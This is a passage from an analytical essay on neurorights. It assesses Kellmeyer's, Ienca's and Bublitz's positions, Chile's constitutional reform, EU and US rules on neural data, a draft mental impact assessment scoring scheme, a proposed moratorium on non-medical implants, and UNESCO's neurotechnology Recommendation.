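His other objection is rights inflation. He reports that critics often say turning more and more ethical norms into rights makes it harder for a society to deal with structural injustice, because every problem becomes somebody's legal claim. He does not fully endorse this criticism, and in a footnote he points to important objections, citing a "deconstruction" of the inflation argument by the legal scholar Jens Theilen. The criticism also applies to Kellmeyer's own approach, because if rights talk distracts from structural injustice, then a "human rights-based approach" does so too, whether or not the rights are new.

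Ienca and Andorno discuss a different version of the worry, that people will stop taking human rights seriously if everything desirable becomes one. They accept this and answer it with two sets of tests for new rights. Under the philosopher James Nickel's tests, a right must, among other things, protect a very important good against a common and serious threat, and most countries must be able to implement it. The international lawyer Philip Alston's tests require a new right to add something to existing law, be capable of winning wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties.

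Ienca and Andorno say that their four rights pass Alston's tests. They argue that cognitive liberty is "immune" to rights inflation because it underlies all other liberties and cannot be reduced to existing rights. This doesn't follow, because a right may be irreducible and still be too vague, or too unpopular with governments, to pass the other tests. It is doubtful whether mental privacy meets even the requirement to add something new, since Ienca and Andorno concede that existing data protection rules could in principle cover information decoded from the brain. They reply that those rules protect information people have already let out, while a new right would also protect the neural activity it comes from. This is a real difference, but a court could also protect neural activity by reading "private life" a little more broadly.

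Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, is much harsher about the proposal of Yuste's Neurorights Initiative. He argues that none of the proposed rights meets the quality criteria that scholars discuss, that the proposal treats the brain as more special than it is, and that its supporters should stop lobbying for it. He finds the underlying moral concern understandable but would address it by developing existing rights.

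Yuste and the Foundation deserve more credit than this suggests. As Ienca says in *On Neurorights*, their *Nature* comment moved the subject from legal analysis to political advocacy and greatly influenced national reforms, above all in Chile. The right to freedom of thought had existed since 1948, but by Bublitz's own account hardly anyone had used it. Their proposal, though legally flawed, may have done more to interest governments than this sound right had in decades.

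### Is Kellmeyer's position a middle one?

Kellmeyer calls his position intermediate between conservatism and reformism. He agrees with the reformists that people are not well protected at present, but he thinks the existing fundamental rights are enough. He therefore sides with the conservatives on the question that divides the two camps, which is whether to add or amend fundamental rights.

He can present this as a middle position partly because he describes conservatism as more complacent than it is. He cites Bublitz as a conservative, yet Bublitz insists that lawyers have a great deal of work to do on the old rights. The three positions in Ligthart and colleagues' paper are more useful here:

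| Position | Are existing rights, as now understood, enough? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New rights | No | Add rights specific to the brain and mind |
| Adaptive interpretation | No | Read and apply existing rights in a new way |
| No change | Yes | None |

They place Bublitz under adaptive interpretation. They found few academic defenders of the view that nothing needs to change, though they often hear it in legal and policy discussions.

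Kellmeyer's position fits best under adaptive interpretation, though he emphasizes applying existing rights more than reinterpreting them. A note in the preprint, for which he was the corresponding author, cites his 2022 chapter, alongside Ienca and Andorno, as an example of the demand for new rights. The citation contradicts the chapter and is probably a mistake, but it shows how easily readers can misclassify a position that uses the word "neurorights" but rejects new rights.

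One passage of the chapter supports a more modest reading. Kellmeyer writes that governing these technologies will be a daunting challenge whether or not new rights ultimately prove necessary. On this reading, he is mainly making a claim about priorities, that existing rights have to be applied to neurotechnology in any case, so this work should not wait for lawyers to agree on whether new ones are needed. That is easier to defend than the claim that existing rights are sufficient, because it would still hold if they turned out to have a real gap.

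Ienca has moved in a similar direction. When Dederer asked at the hearing whether neurorights were originally meant to be new, Ienca replied that he and Andorno had made clear from the start that they remained "normatively agnostic" (our translation). He said they cared about adequate protection, whatever its legal classification, and that after a decade of argument all sides agree on its importance.

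The 2017 paper supports him only in part. Ienca and Andorno do leave the general question open, writing that neurotechnology will force a rethinking of some human rights "or even the creation of new rights". But the paper's title begins "Towards new human rights", and the word "agnostic" does not appear in the text. Ienca and Andorno expressly decline to take a position only on other questions, such as the philosophical foundations of human rights and the debate over moral enhancement. They are not neutral about particular rights. They call current privacy and data protection rights insufficient, propose formal recognition of a right to mental privacy, and write of psychological continuity that "there is a need for a new right".

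Ienca's later work is better described as agnostic. In *On Neurorights* (2021), he suggests treating neurorights by default as new interpretations of existing rights, and accepting one as a new right only if it passes tests like Alston's. This puts the burden of proof on the reformists, and in practice his position differs little from Kellmeyer's.

### Chile as a test case

Reformists have come closest to their goal in Chile. In 2021 the country amended its constitution to protect, in the words of *Cognitive frontiers*, "cerebral activity and its data". The Senate approved a separate bill with rights to personal identity, free will and mental privacy. In August 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the new protections in a ruling against Emotiv, a company that sells wireless EEG headsets for everyday use.

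Reformists see this as a success, because Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and two years later its highest court ruled against a neurotechnology company. But if the judges could have reached the same result without the amendment, the ruling doesn't show that Chile needed it. Chile had long been a party to the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects "physical, mental, and moral integrity" in Article 5 and private life in Article 11. A conservative could argue that, even without the amendment, a company violates those provisions when it mishandles recordings of its customers' brain activity.

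The reformists have a good answer to this. In 2021 the Inter-American Juridical Committee, an advisory body of the Organization of American States, warned that the right to integrity is clear in medicine, where it requires informed consent and confidentiality, but less clear for devices with other purposes. A consumer headset is one such device. Because the amendment explicitly mentions brain activity, the judges did not have to decide whether the older wording covered it.

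The case also blurs the line that Kellmeyer draws between reforming rights and applying them. He counts changes to constitutions as reformism, but he also lists constitutional law among the tools of his own approach and mentions Chile as one of the national initiatives that a multi-level system could build on. The amendment changed a fundamental text, as reformists demand, but it protects goods that the American Convention already covered in more general terms, and it made them easier to enforce against a company in a national court.

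## How Kellmeyer would turn the rights into rules

Human rights mainly bind states, so someone who wants to sue the maker of a headset usually needs an ordinary law to rely on. In the 2022 chapter, Kellmeyer therefore asks for neurorights that are "actionable and justiciable", meaning that people can act on them and courts can enforce them. He thinks this requires a legally binding framework and suggests connecting fundamental rights to specific laws, such as those on consumer protection.

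The chapter does not explain why a state would have to pass such laws. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025), which Kellmeyer co-authored, argues that states have to protect human rights as well as respect them, and that protecting people from a company requires regulating it. The paper bases this duty on the rights to privacy and mental integrity and on the right to health, which the chapter's argument does not use.

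### The levels of governance

Kellmeyer wants multi-level governance, in which self-regulation, national law and international instruments support each other. At the lowest level, scientists and companies regulate themselves. His examples are the ethics policy of the Society for Neuroscience, the largest association of brain researchers, and the Partnership on AI in the private sector. The next level is national law, which includes data protection, consumer protection and other civil laws, as well as constitutions such as Chile's. The highest level consists of treaties and international soft law. Soft law includes recommendations and declarations that guide states without binding them, such as the OECD's 2019 recommendation on neurotechnology.

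In 2022 he found initiatives at several of these levels but no approach that combined them. He also wanted rules that adapt as the devices change, because of the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators can steer a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change.

Courts cannot enforce much of this system. A code of conduct or an international recommendation may influence a company, but it does not usually give a customer grounds to sue. At the hearing of the Deutscher Ethikrat, Bublitz gave a more specific example than any in the chapter of how the levels could work together. Companies already have to analyse the risks of their products. If soft law listed the mental effects that a careful manufacturer tests for, that list could become the accepted state of the art, and regulators could hold companies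 to it.

### One headset under EU law

A hypothetical German company sells an EEG headset online for home use. The headset turns its recordings into a stress score, and the company promises that it will help people find their balance. The company could sign a code of conduct, but it could also withdraw when the code became inconvenient.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation could force the company to test the headset before selling it. In his slides for the hearing, Kellmeyer writes that neurotechnologies count as medical devices under this regulation "even if they have no medical purpose" (our translation). That is too broad, because the regulation covers only those products without a medical purpose that are listed in its Annex XVI. The entry on the brain covers equipment that sends electrical currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields through the skull to change neuronal activity. Bublitz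 and colleagues write that the EU put non-invasive stimulators in the highest risk class, while non-medical devices that only read the brain fall under general rules on product safety and liability. Another of Kellmeyer's slides is closer to the law, because it puts a question mark after the regulation's name where it deals with wellness devices.

The stress headset only records, so the regulation applies only if its maker gives it a medical purpose. Bernáez Timón told the Council that this can depend on a single word, because a device that "supports" mental health may not be subject to the rules for one that "treats" it. Her organisation, the Centre for Future Generations, analysed 100 companies that sell wellness neurotechnology. Roughly half did not clearly disclose that their products lacked medical certification, and nearly 40% gave no evidence for their claims. When the researchers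 used an AI model to classify consumer companies by the claims on their websites, it misclassified half of them as medical.

General product safety law applies to the headset. Bublitz pointed out that every product on the EU market must be safe, and that the European Commission counts mental health as part of safety. But the company has no agreed list of mental risks to check. If some buyers looked at their score twenty times a day and became more anxious, it would be hard to say whether the headset was unsafe or merely annoying.

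The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies, since the recordings are personal data. Article 9 gives extra protection to sensitive data, including health data, but does not name brain data. The headset's stress score might count as health data, while recordings from a brain-controlled game might not. The EU's AI Act also bans a few uses of AI outright. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from the headset, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban does not cover detecting fatigue, which the Act does not treat as an emotion, and it does not apply to a customer using the headset at home.

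The main gap is therefore that, before the headset is sold, nobody has to show that the stress score is accurate or find out how watching it for a year affects people. If the company added an electrode that stimulated the brain, the headset would move from the lightest rules to some of the strictest.

That boundary is less sensible than it looks, because a device can influence people without stimulating them. In *Big Brain Data*, Kellmeyer (2018) imagined an EEG headset that continuously adjusts its wearer's social media feed to her brain activity. The system would influence her through the screen, and over time it might become hard to tell her preferences from the system's. He called such devices hypothetical, but in 2026 Bernáez Timón reported prototypes that connect brain–computer interfaces to language models and adapt what users see to their mental state.

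### Should brain data have their own category?

*Big Brain Data* calls for strong protection of brain data, with encryption on the device and in transit, a record of where the data go, and a default under which companies collect nothing until the user agrees. In one example, a woman with locked-in syndrome spells out messages through a brain–computer interface. She might not mind others reading her request to adjust the bed, but she would mind very much if they read what she told her husband about her fear of death. Kellmeyer asks whether the system should keep logs of her messages at all, and whether a judge could demand them in a dispute about her treatment.

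Kellmeyer did not ask for a special legal category, however. He called brain data a "perhaps special" class of biomedical data, but said later in the paper that the question must remain unresolved because biomedical data had no generally accepted definition. Researchers had already inferred suicide risk from Facebook posts, which nobody would normally call medical. He suggested classifying biomedical data according to the evidence on how people could misuse them.

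In the 2022 chapter, he cites this paper among works suggesting that brain data should be a special category, which overstates what he had written. He then gives a reason against the idea, which is that data from phones, wearables and digital media may allow similar inferences about a person's mind. By March 2026 his view was firmer, and he told the Council that how sensitive data are depends on what people can extract from them and what they use them for. Legislators should therefore regulate uses such as diagnosis, profiling and influencing behaviour, and the risks these create. If they regulated types of data instead, they would always be behind, because each new device could bring a new type.

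Ienca takes a similar view and would focus on the inferences AI draws, since software can also infer emotions from a face. Bublitz would first add "neural data" to Article 9 of the GDPR, and saw an opportunity in the revision of EU digital law then under way. He sees no greater risk in such data than in information about sexual orientation, which Article 9 already covers, and he considers many signals from nerves outside the brain less sensitive. He also doubts that data protection alone can solve the problem, and would ban some kinds of collection outright, for example in gaming.

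Several American states have chosen to regulate neural data as a category. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed laws on them in 2025. These laws illustrate Kellmeyer's concern. California's Senate Bill 1223 excludes information inferred from "nonneural" sources, so a stress score from an EEG headset would be neural data, but the same score inferred from typing would not. Colorado protects neural data as a form of "biological data", but only if a company uses or intends to use them for identification. A headset company that never used brainwaves to identify its customers could fall outside that definition.

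Kellmeyer is right that a category leaves such gaps, but regulating uses is also difficult because they can change after a company has collected the data. He told the Council that researchers might build "neural foundation models", large AI models trained on huge collections of brain recordings as language models are trained on text. A recording that reveals little today could then reveal much more in ten years. Bublitz's amendment would help by providing a rule that applies when the company collects the data, and lawmakers could still regulate uses as well.

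### What Kellmeyer proposed in March 2026

Kellmeyer brought two sets of recommendations to the Council, which was then preparing an opinion on neurotechnology. For medical devices, he wants doctors and regulators to weigh benefits against risks with the patient's vulnerability in mind, without blanket approvals or bans. He also wants doctors to ask for consent again when a patient's capacity to give it fluctuates, and patients to use devices at home only under professional supervision.

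He wants a higher threshold for non-medical devices. Before selling one, a company would have to prove that the device is safe and has the advertised effects, and assess how it affects the mind. The demand for evidence alone could take many products off the market. One of his slides quotes a review of consumer EEG on neurofeedback, a technique in which people try to change their brain activity while watching a display of it. More than 3,000 publications claimed benefits, but only 11 experiments were double-blind with a control group that received fake feedback. In ten of those, the fake feedback worked as well as the real feedback.

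Bernáez Timón would be more permissive. She proposes a separate class of "health-adjacent" devices, with clear labels about the evidence and stricter rules on advertising, partly because long-term recordings from everyday life could be useful to medicine. Good labels might be enough for a headset that only records, since the main harm of an inaccurate stress score is that people believe it. Labels would protect people less from a closed-loop stimulator that changes its wearer's mood without the wearer noticing.

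Kellmeyer also wants red lines. He would prohibit covert, manipulative or subliminal changes to the mind, and any use of neurotechnology to enhance minors. He would also have states rule out practices that breach mental privacy, such as military applications and secret monitoring of attention at work. The military example is far too broad. Ienca told the Council that the American defence research agency DARPA funds more neurotechnology than anyone else, and some of the earliest brain–machine interfaces came out of military research. A red line against weapons that attack the nervous system, which Kellmeyer mentioned in the discussion, would be easier to defend.

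His proposal on remedies does the most to make the rights enforceable in court. Under it, people could claim for harm to their mental integrity even if no data leaked. Suppose the headset company stores its recordings securely but uses them to time advertisements for when customers are exhausted. A customer could argue that the company had exploited her mental state. She would still have to prove that the advertisements harmed her, and Kellmeyer does not say what would count as proof.

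### The draft mental impact assessment

The mental impact assessment is meant to test how a device affects thinking, feeling and the sense of self before anyone sells it. Bublitz and colleagues say that it should imitate realistic use and look for subtle changes, partly through detailed interviews about what users experience. Kellmeyer showed the Council a draft with five steps:

1. Clarify whether the device is for medicine, research or consumers.
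2. Check for red flags, such as manipulative use or use by children and adolescents.
3. Score each criterion from 0 to 3.
4. Add up the scores, adjust for vulnerability and assign a risk class.
5. Impose the conditions for that class, or a ban.

| Class | Score | Mental relevance | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–5 | Low | Consent, data protection, basic monitoring |
| II | 6–10 | Moderate | Ethics or conformity review, supervision, limits on advertising claims |
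| III | 11–16 | High, or a vulnerable target group | Independent assessment, clinical and ethical oversight, register, follow-up |
| IV | 17 or more, or a red flag | Unacceptable or not yet controllable risk | Ban, or use only in narrow research or clinical exceptions |

Suppose the stress headset scores 7, an invented figure. For adults it is in Class II. If the company also sells it to 15-year-olds, the adjustment for vulnerability adds at least two points, and a score of 9 is still Class II. But the same adjustment puts non-medical devices for minors in at least Class III. The draft also lists children and adolescents as a red flag, which moves the headset to Class IV, where a ban is the normal result. One product could therefore fall into three different classes. Kellmeyer could solve this by limiting the red flag to enhancement, which is where he already draws his red line for minors.

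He called the draft a work in progress and said that the criteria still had to be defined. Until they are, the thresholds mean very little. Each criterion is worth up to three points, so without the extra points for vulnerability, a device can reach the 17 needed for Class IV only if there are at least six criteria. With six, it would need 17 of 18 possible points, but with ten it would need 17 of 30.

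Even with better criteria, adding up scores could also put a device with one serious effect in too low a class. A device that permanently changed people's preferences might score 3 on that criterion and 0 on all the others, which would put it in Class I with a total of 3. A rule that the highest score on any serious criterion sets a minimum class would prevent this.

The draft requires an independent assessment only from Class III, so a company that scored its own device would have a strong reason to give it 10 points rather than 11. Bublitz told the Council that companies already run such tests and file away the results if they don't like them.

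Dederer asked where in the law the assessment would belong. Kellmeyer replied that it had no particular place and was more a reform of how regulation works, shifting the focus from data to effects. This answer falls short of his own standard, because a court can't enforce a test that no law requires. Bublitz didn't specify a place either, but his answer is more useful because it points to general product safety law, which already requires a risk analysis. The EU's rules for non-invasive brain stimulators even require manufacturers to reduce psychological risks as far as possible, so for these devices the assessment would mainly spell out an existing duty.

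### A moratorium on non-medical implants

For implants without a medical purpose, Bublitz, Kellmeyer and their colleagues go further and propose banning sales for the time being and banning such implants for children. Neuralink is testing its implants in disabled patients but has said that it wants to serve the general population later. Bublitz told the Council that non-medical implants might be about ten years away.

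Their main reason is that nobody knows what years of non-medical stimulation do to the mind, and results from devices worn on the head may not apply to more powerful implants. An implant can also send signals into the brain without going through the senses, which gives people less control over what reaches them. Bublitz and colleagues compare implants with the smartphone, which billions of people adopted before researchers understood its effects on attention. A product is hard to withdraw once people depend on it, and lawsuits start only after the harm has happened. They also worry that workers might feel pressure to get an implant to stay competitive, and that a company might claim property rights in a device that has become part of someone's body.

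The moratorium would end once researchers had developed and tested the mental impact assessment, the effects on individuals and society were better understood, and effective regulators were in place. Schlögl-Flierl asked how long this would take, but neither Kellmeyer nor Bublitz named a period. Kellmeyer called the moratorium temporary and clearly limited, but only its scope is clear. Its length is especially uncertain because the paper also requires "other thorny questions" to be resolved first, and opponents could always find another. A fixed review date would make the promise of a temporary moratorium more credible.

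The evidence is also a problem. Bublitz and colleagues expect to learn a great deal from patients with implants but warn that clinical findings may not apply to healthy people who use a device differently and without a doctor. Researchers would therefore have to study implants in healthy volunteers, who would undergo brain surgery with no medical benefit. The moratorium covers sales and would allow such studies, but an ethics committee might reject them.

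Other drawbacks are easier to limit. If companies had to pay for the assessment alone, only the largest could afford it, so Bublitz and colleagues suggest public funding and open publication of the results. They also cite the EU's rules on stimulators as a cautionary example, because those rules put research devices in the highest risk class too and drew fierce criticism from neuroscientists. A moratorium deprives consumers of almost nothing as long as nobody has a non-medical implant to sell, so Bublitz's argument that it would give companies a reason to develop good tests is strongest now. Kellmeyer was firmer about the moratorium on his slides than in his talk. On one slide he called a temporary moratorium necessary until the effects and safeguards are clear. In the talk he asked whether such implants should be allowed at all, and he defended the moratorium when Schlögl-Flierl brought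 it up.

### The UNESCO Recommendation and its critics

The most important new international text is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. According to the Canada, Germany and UK National Commissions for UNESCO (2026), more than 190 countries adopted it in November 2025. It is soft law, so governments are not legally bound to follow it. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that the Recommendation urges governments to protect mental privacy, ensure fair access to therapies and prevent misuse by companies and employers. UNESCO's press release on the adoption, *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025), adds that it advises against non-therapeutic use in children.

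Much of this agrees with Kellmeyer's proposals, but the Recommendation treats data differently. Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’* (2025) reports that the Recommendation defines neural data as a new category needing protection. The Recommendation also covers other information that could reveal mental states, which brings it closer to the position of Ienca, who belonged to the expert group that drafted it. A state that followed it would protect both neural recordings and the conclusions drawn from them, avoiding some of the gaps in California's definition.

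Kellmeyer's main criticism of UNESCO's Recommendation concerns disabled people. He presented it to the Council, drawing on *UNESCO's Recommendation on Neurotechnology* (Bublitz, Bariffi and colleagues, 2025), an article he co-wrote. He says on his slides that the Recommendation does not fully match the UN disability convention and follows a "repair paradigm" (our translation), in which disability is a defect that technology should fix. He wants rules that start from disabled people's right to take part in society and that take account of past abuses such as forced psychiatric treatment. The article appeared in July 2025, four months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, so its objections may not apply to the final text. In his talk, Kellmeyer put the point more mildly, saying that some aspects of the convention could still be added.

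The objection draws on the social model of disability, which attributes disability largely to barriers in society. Geneva Academy's *In Brief Neurotechnologies Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2026) also lists this model among the questions neurotechnology raises, alongside the promise of restored movement and better communication. The two ideas can conflict over money, because a city that pays for a few experimental implants may have less for ramps and personal assistants, which would help many more people.

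Kellmeyer's practical response is to involve disabled people in the research. In his project PRIVETDIS, on neurotechnology and mental privacy, they work as co-researchers and helped write the interview guide. He distinguishes several degrees of participation, from instructing people, to consulting them, to designing things with them, to research that communities organise themselves. Co-research ranks well above consultation but below community-organised research. He told the Council that a high degree of participation takes enormous effort and can be an emotional and moral burden for those involved.

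The same approach could improve his draft assessment, which adds points for users who have a limited capacity to consent or who suffer greatly. The extra points are meant to protect these users, but they also make it harder to bring them a device they may want more than anyone else does. Disabled co-researchers might also score some effects differently. Someone like Rita Leggett, who regarded her implant as part of herself, might count this attachment as a benefit, while a regulator would see it as dependence.
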